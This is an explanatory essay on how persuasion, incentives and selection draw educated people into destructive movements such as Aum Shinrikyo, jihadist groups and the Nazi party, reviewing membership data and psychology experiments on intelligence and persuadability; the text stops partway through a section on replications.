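# How persuasion draws capable people into destructive ideological movements

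## What it means to be persuaded into a destructive movement

Educated and highly skilled people have joined movements that killed or gravely abused others, among them the Nazi party, violent Islamist groups and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. Psychologists, sociologists and historians have tried to work out how much persuasion contributed to their joining. More recently, AI researchers have also wanted to know whether a conversational AI system could draw people into similar movements.

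Kenichi Hirose was one such recruit. He graduated top of his year in applied physics at Waseda University in Tokyo in 1987, then researched superconductivity and published a paper with his supervisor. In 1988 he came by chance on the books of Shoko Asahara, Aum's founder, and began writing to him. The next year, at Asahara's request, he turned down a job at the electronics company NEC and joined the group. On 20 March 1995 he and four other members used umbrella tips to pierce plastic bags of the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured; a fourteenth victim, bedridden since the attack, died in 2020. According to Tokyo Weekender, Hirose later said he had envied the people who could just walk out of there.

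The usual explanation for how a man with that training got from a book to that train is that somebody persuaded him, and it may be right. But "persuaded" can mean several different things, and a person can also end up in such a group without anybody persuading him of much.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion here means any communication, fair or unfair, meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is the fair kind, which gives the person relevant facts and sound reasons they can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a bias. Coercion is not persuasion, because it works by threat or by removing the person's options.

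These definitions closely follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). That paper is about text from AI systems, but its distinctions come from philosophers writing about people, so the terms apply equally to a recruiter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on an AI model, adds a useful test for rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

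Suppose a physics student goes to a free yoga class at her university, and the organiser wants her to come to a residential retreat. If he tells her who runs the retreat, what it costs, what the group teaches and what its critics object to, and gives her a week to think, he is using rational persuasion, even if she later regrets going. If he falsely tells her that the retreat is a stress-relief course with no connection to any religion, he is using deception, the form of manipulation that works by planting a false belief.

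Now suppose he tells no lies. He waits until the end of an all-night meditation session, praises her insight, and truthfully says that one place is left and that he needs an answer now. This is still manipulation, because he is relying on tiredness, flattery and the fear of missing out when he should be giving her reasons. If he instead threatens to send her parents something she confessed in class unless she comes, he is coercing her. Her reasoning is sound, and she goes because he has made staying away worse.

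El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between influence that bypasses reason, so that the person never gets to assess it, and influence that counters reason by stirring an emotion or desire the person is quite aware of. If that is right, someone clever enough to notice flattery may well be swayed by it anyway.

Real cases are harder to classify than the yoga class. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that some authors reserve the word "persuasion" for the rational kind. Jones and Bergen prefer the broad sense, partly because anyone told to change another person's mind is likely to mix rational and non-rational methods, and partly because there may be no clear line between the two. They give the selective use of facts as an example.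 An organiser who describes only the people whom meditation helped has said nothing false, but it isn't obvious whether his persuasion is rational. It is therefore safer to classify particular tactics than whole recruitments.

A terrible outcome also doesn't prove manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who has good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal but cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A recruit can likewise reason well from what she knows and still join a destructive movement because of what she doesn't know.

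Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations looked into Aum within months of the attack and found what they considered strong evidence that it used mind-altering drugs, sleep deprivation and isolation in recruiting (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995). Drugging recruits is a form of manipulation, even though a drug is not a communication, because it weakens their reasoning while they listen to a sermon. Isolation is also manipulation as long as recruits are free to leave, but it becomes coercion if they are locked in.

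### Destructive movements and capable people

A destructive ideological movement is a group whose members kill or gravely abuse people in the name of its central doctrine. The definition rests on what members do rather than what they believe, since plenty of harmless groups expect the end of the world or revere a living teacher. Aum began as a yoga studio in 1984, as Morioka (2025) recounts in *How to Live in a Post-Religious Age*, and its teaching only later came to justify murder. Criminal cases eventually established Aum's part in 28 killings, according to Inoue (2018) in *オウム真理教事件を契機に創発した議論の展開* (roughly, "How debate developed after the Aum affair").

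This test works best in hindsight. In late 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who had criticised the group on television, along with his wife and child, and nobody found the bodies for six years. Someone who joined in 1990 had little chance of knowing that the movement was destructive. The test also applies to the group, not to each person in it. The Senate staff thought that tens of thousands of members were innocent devotees and that an inner circle knew what was going on.

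"Capable" is also ambiguous. It can mean a high score on a test of ability, a higher education, or a scarce professional skill, and a person can have one without the others. A degree reflects family money and the admission rules of the day as well as ability, and someone who left school at fifteen may score very well on a reasoning test. Aum's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and its lawyer, Yoshinobu Aoyama, had been the youngest person to pass the national bar exam. But Aum also sought skills learned outside universities, and tried to recruit soldiers from an elite airborne brigade for their military training. Former members told the Senate staff that the group had recruited poorly educated people too, for building work and for its own armed force. The staff's list of leading members gives degrees and jobs but no test scores, so it is evidence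 about education and skill and only indirectly about intelligence.

Destructive movements have good reason to want capable people, most obviously for their technical skill. Aum's science ministry, which reportedly had more than 300 members, was critical to producing its sarin. Capable recruits can also help run an organisation, and Aum had 24 departments modelled on those of the Japanese government. They can make a group look respectable too. Fumihiro Joyu, a Waseda graduate and former space-agency engineer, became Aum's spokesman and was winning teenage admirers even after the subway attack. Skill did not guarantee results, though, and Aum's biological weapons programme failed, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

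### Five ways in

Five graduates who join a movement in the same month could each have come to it by a different route.

One way to be persuaded into a destructive movement is to encounter its doctrine and come to believe it. This is usually what people have in mind when they ask how anyone could fall for such a movement. The defendant in a Japanese judgment (Courts of Japan, 2002) is a clear example. He was a qualified vet studying for a doctorate in medicine when, around December 1986, he happened to read a book by the movement's leader and was impressed by it. He joined about three months later, and in November 1988 he gave up his studies to become a renunciate, a full-time member who has left ordinary life.

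Another recruit joined because a friend, perhaps her boyfriend or lab partner, already belonged, and she picked up the doctrine later or never really did. She was persuaded if the friend talked her into joining, even though the appeal may have been about good company and hardly at all about Armageddon, but not if she just went along.

Tsuchiya reportedly joined Aum because it had better research facilities than his university. The Senate staff took this claim from the *Japan Times*, so it is second-hand. An honest offer of a laboratory may be a good reason to take the post, but it is not a reason to believe the doctrine. Joyu's account is harder to classify, because the appeal it describes is both a career offer and flattery. He told *Tokyo Weekender* in 2016 that Asahara had warned followers that they would just be part of the crowd in ordinary companies but could go down in history with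 him.

Other people yield to threats. In Aum, the clearest evidence of threats concerns people who were already members. Watanabe's *暑い日* ("Hot Day"), a former member's account in a Japanese government archive, describes five escapes and about three months of confinement, part of it in a shipping container in midsummer heat, where her captors would not let her sleep or lie down. Yasuo Hayashi, who carried sarin onto the subway, told the court that he hadn't wanted to do it but knew he couldn't run away. He was on trial for murder and had a strong motive to say this, but Aum had killed followers who left or tried to.

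Watanabe's account also shows how a threat can depend on earlier persuasion. She writes that she felt no pain as she fled through thorn bushes because she was so afraid of falling into hell. Unlike a locked container, which would frighten anyone, hell frightens only people who already believe in it.

The last of the five agreed with the group, or very nearly, before it reached him. Fair Observer's *Cult Attraction* (2015) describes a student of Indian philosophy who had read more than 2,000 books on religion by the time he picked up Aum's. This shows prior interest, not prior agreement. A second judgment from the Courts of Japan concerns a law student who had read occult magazines since high school and had tried several new religions. He went to Asahara's seminar after reading a magazine article about the leader's levitation, so his curiosity was his own. But he then took a job with a food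 company, and he left it only after Asahara strongly urged him to become a live-in disciple. His prior interest explains why he went to the seminar but not why he resigned, which took persuasion.

Only some of these routes are persuasion, and the list of names doesn't show which, because it would show only five graduates and one date. Telling the routes apart would require knowing what each person believed before the first contact, whom they knew in the group, what it offered them and what they feared would happen if they refused. Even Hirose is not a pure case of persuasion. He read the books and was drawn in, but around the same time he had begun to wonder whether what he had learned at university could help society.

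### From contact to action

It helps to divide the path into stages, because an explanation that works for one of them may be useless for the next:

1. Contact: the person meets the group, a member or its writings.
2. Interest: the person comes back for more, by reading, asking or attending.
3. Joining: the person becomes a member.
4. Commitment: the person gives up something hard to recover, such as a job, savings or a home.
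5. Action: the person takes part in killing or grave abuse, or knowingly helps.

The doctoral student in the 2002 judgment took about three months to go from contact to joining, and a further twenty to go from joining to commitment. Prosecutors charged him in 1995, more than six years after he had left his studies, and the court sentenced him to death for murder. Not everyone follows this order. Someone who wants a laboratory may skip interest in the doctrine, and people drop out at every stage. One former member testified that a third of Asahara's disciples left when the yoga school became a religion in 1987.

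Very few people who join a destructive movement take part in its violence. Aum claimed up to 65,000 members, including 30,000 to 50,000 in Russia. That leaves 15,000 to 35,000 elsewhere, most of them presumably in Japan, where police had arrested about 400 by the time the Senate staff wrote their report. Those arrests amount to roughly 1 to 3 percent of the members outside Russia. The figure is rough because Aum supplied the membership numbers and an arrest does not prove guilt, but it is enough to show that explaining why people joined Aum does not explain why some of them killed.

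Tomomasa Nakagawa, a member whom Japan later executed, made the same distinction in a memoir from death row. According to the Cult Education Institute's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir*, he wrote that no member had imagined taking part in killing when they joined, and that Asahara chose those who trusted him deeply and gave them the orders. Nakagawa can hardly have known what every member imagined, but if he is right about how Asahara chose, the people who reached the last stage were not a random sample of those at the stage before.

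### Three statistical terms

That is a selection effect, a pattern among members that comes from who applied or whom the group accepted, and not from what persuasion did to them. Whom a group invites can produce the same effect. Aum relied heavily on universities for its recruits, according to Times Higher Education's *A graphic warning from Japan* (2005). Suppose a group invites 900 students and 100 other people, and 2% of each accept. It gains 18 students and 2 others. Nine-tenths of its new members are students, and commentators will ask what makes students so gullible, although the students in this example were exactly as hard to persuade as everybody else.

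Researchers usually report experimental results in percentage points. If 10% of the people who get a leaflet come to a meeting, and 15% of those who get a call from a friend do, the call raises attendance by 5 percentage points compared with the leaflet. That is also a 50% increase, which sounds much larger. The difference between the two measures matters most for rare events. An increase from 1 person in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 doubles the rate but adds one hundredth of a percentage point.

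Those percentages come from a sample, and another sample would give slightly different ones. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how much chance alone could have shifted it. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group, the interval around the 5-point effect runs from about −4 to +14 points, so the friend may have made no difference. With 2,500 in each group, it runs from about 3 to 7 points. A larger sample doesn't correct selection bias, though. A register of a million members, all from university campuses, would give a precise but wrong estimate of who is easy to persuade.

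## What membership records show about education and skill

Writers on militant Islam have remarked since the early 1980s on how many engineers it attracts, but for more than twenty years nobody checked whether they were right. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) set out to count the engineers.

### A list of 404 names

"Engineers of Jihad" lists 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. The largest block, 126 names, came from an earlier study of international jihadists. Another 75 were behind major attacks such as the 1998 US embassy bombings in Africa and September 11. A further 81 belonged to Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist organisation, and their details came partly from its own websites. The rest came from smaller sources, including Singapore government documents on the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah.

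This sample isn't random, because people tend to get onto such lists by being leaders, dying in an attack or being captured by a government that publishes its findings. Gambetta and Hertog accept that their sources probably miss low-ranking members, who may well have had less schooling.

Schooling is known for 284 of the 404 people on the list. Of these, 196 (69%) had entered higher education, whether or not they finished. In the Arab world of the 1980s, when many of these men were of student age, the enrolment rate in higher education was about 12%. The schooling of the other 120 people is unknown, but even if none of them had entered higher education, the share would still be 48.5% (196 of 404). Missing records therefore can't explain the gap, although the way names got onto the list might explain some of it.

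The subjects they studied are more surprising. Gambetta and Hertog found the subject for 178 of the 196, and 78 of those had studied engineering. Islamic studies came a distant second with 34. Engineers thus made up 43.8% of the militants with a known subject, compared with 18.0% of male students in their home countries. The usual way to compare two such shares is to turn each into odds, meaning the number of engineers for every non-engineer:

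- Among the militants there were 78 engineers and 100 others, so the odds are 78 ÷ 100 = 0.78.
- Among male students there were 18 engineers for every 82 others, so the odds are 18 ÷ 82 = 0.22.
- Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.5.

An engineering student was about three and a half times as likely to end up on the list as a male student of any other subject, and about 2.4 times as likely as the average male student, engineers included. Even if none of the 18 people whose subject is unknown was an engineer, the odds among the militants would fall to 78 ÷ 118, or 0.66, and the ratio would still be 3.

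Gambetta and Hertog also compare engineers with all working men and get a much larger figure, nine times the expected share. That figure depends on excluding Singapore, which has an exceptionally large number of engineers. Including it lowers the figure to about five and a half. Whichever ratio one uses, the base rate is so low that hardly any engineers join violent groups.

### Where the pattern breaks

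A second list covered 265 people living in Western countries who had come to the authorities' attention for attacks or plots there. Gambetta and Hertog found the education of only 54 of them, 33 of whom had been to university. That is 61% of the known cases, but only 12.5% of the whole list if everyone whose education is unknown is counted as not having gone. They prefer the lower figure because reporters who mention one plotter's degree would be unlikely to leave out his accomplice's. They also found the occupations of 38 of the people whose education was unknown, and none had a professional job. Their reading is probably right. The same assumption gives 48.5% for the Muslim world, so Western militants do seem to have been much less educated.

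Few of the Western members were graduates, but 13 of the 22 graduates whose subject is known were engineers. This sample is too small to show whether engineers were more dominant in the West than elsewhere, since the 95% confidence interval for their share runs from roughly 39% to 80%.

Engineers are unusually rare among Saudi militants. Combining their own list with another researcher's data on Saudi insurgents, Gambetta and Hertog found only 2 engineers among the 20 Saudi militants whose field of study was known. In the September 11 plot, seven of the ten non-Saudis involved were engineers, compared with one of the fifteen Saudis.

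Violent left-wing groups in West Germany and Italy had plenty of graduates but almost no engineers. None of the 17 Red Army Faction members with known higher education was an engineer, and only one of 16 Italian left-wing militants who had been to university was. Law and the humanities were the main subjects. Left-wing groups in Iran and Turkey did have many engineers, which makes the pattern hard to explain by doctrine alone. On the far right, graduates of any kind were scarce. Among 287 German and Austrian extremists, Gambetta and Hertog found 29 with higher education, of whom 6 were engineers.

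Perhaps the most telling contrast is between violent and peaceful Islamists. Gambetta and Hertog compared those who had studied engineering with those who had studied other elite subjects, such as medicine or science. Engineers made up 77% of this combined group in violent organizations but only 40% in non-violent ones. Doctors and scientists were evidently drawn to political Islam too, but were less likely than engineers to be in its violent groups. The comparison is rough because most of the non-violent people were members of parliament or party founders, who may differ from militants in many other ways.

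### Why engineers?

Recruitment through friends may well explain how many engineers a particular group has, but it doesn't explain why so many separate groups have them. If the first few members of a group happen to be engineering students, they will recruit their friends, who are also engineering students. Gambetta and Hertog argue that this accident would have had to happen repeatedly, because their list contains at least four clusters that grew up independently, in North Africa, South-East Asia, Palestine and the international jihadist movement, and engineers are common in all of them.

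A second possibility is that the groups wanted people who could build bombs. Gambetta and Hertog say they found no evidence of this. A few specialists can make the bombs for a whole organisation, many of the engineers in Hamas held senior management posts that involved no technical work, and movements with little-educated members, such as the IRA, were no less destructive. Yet they also cite a British intelligence dossier which claimed that recruiters were searching campuses for people with technical qualifications, particularly in engineering and IT. They think the recruiters wanted a certain type of mind. But the recruiters could just as easily have wanted technical skills, as Aum certainly did, so the technical explanation should not be ruled out.

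Their own explanation has two parts, and the first is a mindset. They suggest that engineering appeals to people who like order and clear answers, and that such people are drawn to the strict hierarchies of Islamist and far-right doctrine. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of the male engineers were both conservative and religious, a higher share than in any other field. The fields ranked the same way among undergraduates, even in their first semesters, so engineers probably hold these views before they start their courses.

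Findings about American professors may not apply to students in Cairo, however. In a 1998 survey of 16 mostly Western countries, Gambetta and Hertog found that engineers were no more religious than other graduates and not significantly further to the right. But 13.9% of engineers were both religious and right-wing, compared with the 9.4% expected by chance, which is weak support for the theory.

The second part is blocked careers. In much of the Middle East, engineering programs were hard to get into and carried great prestige, and governments promised graduates a leading role in building the nation. Then the economies stalled, especially after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, and the remaining jobs often went to people with connections. The Saudi case is consistent with this explanation, because Saudi engineers had no trouble finding work and very few of them appear among the militants.

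But doctors and scientists faced many of the same disappointments, so Gambetta and Hertog combine the two explanations. They argue that frustration explains why so many graduates turned to radical Islam, and mindset explains why engineers were the ones who went on to violence. This fits nearly everything in their data, but a close fit is expected because they developed the combined explanation after seeing the pattern. The Saudi check is also based on just 20 people.

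They later expanded the argument into a book, *Engineers of Jihad* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2016), which keeps both explanations and adds new datasets. According to the book, doctors are less overrepresented than engineers among militants in the Muslim world and are not overrepresented in the West. Cherif (2016) reviewed the book favourably overall but thought the surveys behind the mindset theory were too limited in reach. That criticism seems fair, because the evidence that engineers are overrepresented is much stronger than the evidence about how they think.

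### German doctors and students

In *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989), the historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi party, a larger share than among lawyers or teachers. By the end of the war, the party had around eight million members, roughly one German in ten. Comparing the two figures exaggerates how much more likely doctors were to join, because the whole population includes children, and both doctors and party members were mostly adult men. Still, advanced training clearly did not stop many doctors from joining.

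The doctors' membership cards can't show how many of them believed in Nazism. The party had about 850,000 members when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and some 2.5 million by May, when it closed its rolls to most applicants. Many of the newcomers joined because the party was now in power. Membership could help a doctor get a post or a promotion, and the regime was driving Jewish doctors out of practice, which left their jobs and patients to others. Doctors who joined for these reasons were drawn more by incentives than by persuasion.

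Careerism is a poor explanation for the Nazis' early support among German students, who turned to the party before the country as a whole did. The Nazi students' league won a majority on the student council at Erlangen in 1929 and took over the leadership of the national student union in July 1931, a year and a half before Hitler became chancellor. In the national election of September 1930, only 18% of voters chose the Nazis.

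These results don't show that university made students Nazis. German students of the time were mostly young men from middle-class families, heading for professions with too many applicants, so their age, sex, class and prospects could all have mattered more than their studies. Votes in student elections also reflect only the students who voted. But the results do show that higher education doesn't reliably put people off such a movement.

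### The Islamic State's paperwork

The Islamic State kept forms on its recruits, whereas historians usually have to reconstruct a movement's membership from fragmentary evidence. Recruits arriving in Syria answered 23 questions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding ISIS*, these covered their education, religious training, fighting experience, recommendations and willingness to prepare for a suicide mission. A defector leaked the files in 2016. Early reports put the number of recruits at more than 20,000, but the Combating Terrorism Center, in *The Caliphate's Global Workforce*, counted just over 4,600 unique records in the set it received, most of them from 2013 and 2014.

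The forms appear to be genuine. The Express Tribune reports that the Center matched about 98% of them against US Defense Department records, and that they cover around 30% of the estimated 15,000 recruits who entered Syria in the period. The forms are a much better source than a list of people who made the news, because they include recruits nobody had heard of.

The World Bank analysed 3,803 foreign recruits from the leaked files in its *MENA Economic Monitor, October 2016* (2016). Of these recruits, 69% had at least secondary education, according to Defense One (2016). Gambetta and Hertog also found 69%, but for higher education. A little over a quarter of the recruits in the World Bank's analysis had university-level education, according to The Independent's *Secret Isis files reveal fighters are relatively educated and well-off but unemployed*. Another 15% had not finished secondary school,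 and 2% were illiterate.

According to a World Bank report passage reproduced by Human Rights Voices (2016), recruits from the Middle East, North Africa and South and East Asia had significantly more schooling than was typical in their regions. The Bank blamed radicalisation on a lack of economic inclusion. This resembles the blocked-careers argument, but the forms don't record what had disappointed recruits, only what they had done.

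According to RUSI's *Friends, Sponsors and Bureaucracy*, the education figures are claims made on arrival forms, which were filled in by recruits or on their behalf. A man hoping for a good position had a reason to exaggerate. The records also cover only people who managed to travel to a war zone abroad, and leave out those who were equally convinced but couldn't afford the fare. Making the journey takes money, a passport and some ability to plan, all of which educated people are more likely to have.

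The Bank also found that the share of recruits who were administrators rose with education and, more surprisingly, so did the share who were suicide fighters. This does not establish that education makes people readier to die for a cause, because the form asked about willingness, and a recruit may have given the answer he thought would impress the man recording it.

### Who volunteers and who gets in

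All these records describe members. To say anything about who is open to a movement's message, one also needs to know about the people who volunteered and were turned away. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita showed why in *The Quality of Terror* (2005), a mathematical model of terrorist recruitment. Its logic goes like this:

1. People with poor prospects have less to lose by joining a violent group, so among those who sympathise with it, the less able and less educated are more likely to volunteer.
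2. The group has more volunteers than it can use.
3. Able recruits are more useful to it, because they are less likely to bungle an attack or get caught.
4. The group therefore takes the ablest volunteers and sends the rest home.
5. Its members end up better educated than its volunteers, and may be better educated than the whole population.

Suppose a district has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are graduates. Education makes no difference to support for the group, and 1% of graduates and 1% of non-graduates volunteer, which gives 20 graduates and 80 others. The group has 20 places, tests all 100 volunteers, and accepts 14 graduates and 6 others. Graduates are now 70% of its members, compared with 20% of the district's adults. The odds ratio, calculated as for the engineers, is more than 9, although graduates and non-graduates were equally willing to join.

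Membership records can even suggest the opposite of what happened. Suppose graduates are only half as likely to volunteer, so that 10 come forward along with the same 80 others. If 7 of the 10 pass the test and 13 others fill the remaining places, graduates make up 35% of the group. Anyone who looked only at the members would conclude that education drew people in, when in this district it made them less likely to volunteer.

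In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a shrinking economy also gives the group a better pool of volunteers to choose from, because able people who lose good jobs have less to give up by joining. Unemployment may likewise have left the Middle Eastern engineers with less to lose, as well as making them angrier.

*Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (2007), by the economists Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi, examines the biographies and attacks of Palestinian suicide bombers. Organisers gave older and better-educated bombers more important targets. These bombers were also less likely to fail and caused more casualties. Part of the difference in casualties must come from the targets, since important targets are often crowded. But the study supports the third step of the argument, that ability is useful to such a group, and it shows that organisers matched people to tasks. It doesn't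 show whether they turned volunteers away, because rejected volunteers aren't in the data.

Screening can also explain why the people on the Western list were less educated. A handful of friends planning an attack in a European city have no pool of applicants, so they can't be selective. Screening explains the engineers less well, because a group that simply wanted able people should be just as pleased with doctors, who had to get into equally selective courses. It can account for the shortage of doctors in violent groups only if the groups also wanted engineering skills or engineers were more willing to join.

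### Education as a risk factor

One way around the problem of screening is to survey large numbers of ordinary people instead of members. Researchers have done this many times, and Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, pooled the results of 127 studies from OECD countries. They separated three outcomes: radical attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviour (having taken part in it). For each outcome, they calculated the correlation with education on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and a negative figure means that more educated people tended to be less radical.

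| Outcome | Correlation with education | 95% confidence interval | People (number of estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 72,528 (30) |
| Intentions | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.03 | 5,660 (12) |
| Behaviour | −0.04 | −0.12 to 0.04 | 66,247 (13) |

Only the correlation between education and radical attitudes is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it is tiny. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one factor that goes with the other. The square of 0.07 is about 0.005, so education would account for about half of one percent of the differences in radical attitudes. The correlation was much the same for Islamist, left-wing and right-wing attitudes. Being a student made no difference to attitudes, though it went with slightly stronger radical intentions in two small samples.

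Studies of behaviour varied widely around the average, and almost all of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The true correlation with education in a particular setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.2. Education may therefore be associated with more violence in some movements and less in others, as the left-wing and right-wing groups on Gambetta and Hertog's lists would suggest. Wolfowicz and colleagues' results rule out a strong effect in the same direction everywhere, at least in the rich democracies they covered. Their review left out Egypt and other countries outside the OECD, where many of the educated militants came from.

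Other factors correlated far more strongly with violent behaviour. The correlation was 0.63 for earlier time in prison, 0.37 for recent job loss and 0.35 for a criminal record. The job-loss figure comes from only two estimates, but it fits the idea that blocked careers matter more than schooling.

The same review allows a partial test of the engineering mindset. Gambetta and Hertog had guessed that engineers dislike ambiguity and want firm answers, a trait psychologists measure as the "need for closure". Its correlation with radical attitudes was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, though only 703 people had taken the test. Authoritarianism, which includes deference to authority and hostility to outsiders, correlated at 0.25. If a mindset explains the pattern, authoritarianism seems a better candidate than the need for closure.

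These findings can be reconciled with the membership records because a survey measures who sympathises, while a membership list records who sympathised, volunteered and was accepted. Education could have almost no bearing on sympathy and still be very common among the members of a group that selects its recruits. One weakness of the surveys is that they depend on people admitting to a stranger that they approve of violence, and educated respondents may be better at guessing which answer is acceptable.

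Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) looked well beyond the rich democracies in a newer study, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*. They questioned 10,407 people in 40 countries, including Algeria and Egypt, and 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. They tested the twelve strongest correlates of radical intentions from the earlier review against one another. Education correlated too weakly to be included. Three factors held up in the general population: finding moral excuses for violence, an obsessive attachment to a cause, and feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. Among the prisoners, the first two held up, but the evidence for perceived discrimination was weaker.

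The tournament can't show what education does, because it didn't include education and its respondents were unusually well educated, averaging 4.0 on a scale where 4 meant a bachelor's degree. But their schooling makes the result more relevant to capable people. Some respondents were still much more willing than others to use violence for their cause, and they differed from the rest in how they felt about the cause and whether they could excuse the violence.

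## Whether intelligence protects people from persuasion

Membership records show that capable people join destructive movements, but not whether they were easier or harder to persuade than other people. Some people assume that intelligence lets a person recognize bad arguments, while others suspect that clever people are especially good at convincing themselves. Psychologists have tested both ideas, but mostly on ordinary volunteers and topics, so their results apply only indirectly to recruits.

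### Taking a message in and yielding to it

In the late 1960s the American social psychologist William McGuire proposed a model in which intelligence can work in both directions. A message changes someone's mind only if they take it in, which McGuire called reception, and then accept it, which he called yielding. So:

chance of attitude change = chance of reception × chance of yielding

The second term is the chance that a person yields once they have taken in the message. Intelligence should raise the chance of reception, because intelligent people follow more of what they hear or read, but lower the chance of yielding, because they also think of more objections.

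The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell shows the chance of reception, then the chance of yielding. Only the chance of reception changes between messages.

| Ability | Ordinary speech | Simple slogan | Dense treatise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Middling | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| High | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

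Everyone understands the slogan, so it moves the least able people most. The speech moves people of middling ability most, because they understand enough of it to be affected but not enough to pick it apart. The treatise moves the most able people most, although four in five of those who understand it still reject it. This happens because other people give up on it, not because the most able have become more gullible.

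A movement that recruits through long, difficult writings could end up with unusually able followers, even if ability makes people sceptical, because able people are more likely to understand the writings. A recruiter who patiently explains the doctrine in person should draw a wider range of people, because he makes everyone more likely to understand it.

The model's weakness is that it can fit almost any result if researchers can choose the probabilities afterwards. Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood checked it against earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992). They found that people of lower intelligence were, on average, more influenced than people of higher intelligence. The peak in the middle appeared for self-esteem, where people with moderate levels were the easiest to influence.

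This is the most direct evidence against the idea that intelligent people are generally easier to persuade. It doesn't refute McGuire, since an experiment that compares only a high-scoring group with a low-scoring one can't show whether persuadability peaks between them. Laboratory messages also tend to be short and clear, and under his model, intelligence should protect people best against such messages.

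*Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) argued that competent people resist persuasion because they produce counterarguments, and that their reception of the message was unlikely to matter much. But someone who is good at producing counterarguments can use them against sound criticism as well as against a recruiter.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

Intelligence may make people better at motivated reasoning, which favours a conclusion they already want to reach. In *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence* (1991), David Perkins and colleagues asked people to give reasons on both sides of a public issue. Those with higher IQs produced more reasons for their own side, but not more for the other side. If this holds generally, more intelligent members of a movement will be better at arguing that its critics are wrong.

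The best-known experiment on the subject comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of made-up results to interpret. For some participants the table was about a skin cream. For others it was about whether banning concealed handguns had increased or reduced crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the numbers for one version:

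| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Cities with the ban did better, because a smaller share of them had an increase in crime. At a glance the ban seems to have failed, because 223 is much bigger than either 75 or 107, but there were more than twice as many cities with the ban as without it. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer, but the quick answer was wrong in every version.

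Overall, 59% of participants answered incorrectly. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% of those who saw the skin cream table answered correctly, compared with 57% of those who saw a gun table. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream. On guns, people did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was wider among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues estimated the gap at 45 percentage points for partisans who got seven questions right on the numeracy test and 25 points for those who got three right. The 20-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 36.

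They explain it like this:

1. A participant glances at the table and gets the quick, wrong answer.
2. If that answer suits their politics, they stop there, however good they are with numbers.
3. If it doesn't, they have a reason to look again.
4. Only numerate people are likely to find the mistake when they look again, so only they get to the right answer, which is also the one they wanted.

The details support this account. When the right answer suited their politics, highly numerate conservatives did 21 points better than less numerate ones, and highly numerate liberals 32 points better. When it didn't, the advantage fell to 3 and 11 points, neither distinguishable from zero. So even if one takes the experiment at face value, numerate people were more divided because they were right more often when the answer suited their politics, not because they were wrong more often than others.

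Kahan and colleagues think this can be a sensible way to behave. One voter's opinion about handguns has no effect on crime, but a voter with the wrong opinion may lose friends. The argument seems even stronger for someone who lives and works inside a movement and could lose everyone they know by doubting it. It is weaker for the decision to join, since giving up a career for a false doctrine does the believer serious harm.

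### Attempts to repeat it

Most other teams have not found that the bias grows with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite ten earlier attempts to find this pattern. One succeeded, six failed and three gave mixed results. The successful one was Nurse and Grant's (2019) Australian study of climate change, *I'll See It When I Believe It*.

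This count makes the evidence against Kahan look slightly stronger than it is. One of the six failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 people and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans in any scenario. If people show no political bias on a topic, numeracy has no bias to magnify. Another failure came from Ballarini and Sloman, who were mainly testing a way to reduce bias. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. The original researchers also suggested that other teams had failed because their samples were small and didn't represent the American public.

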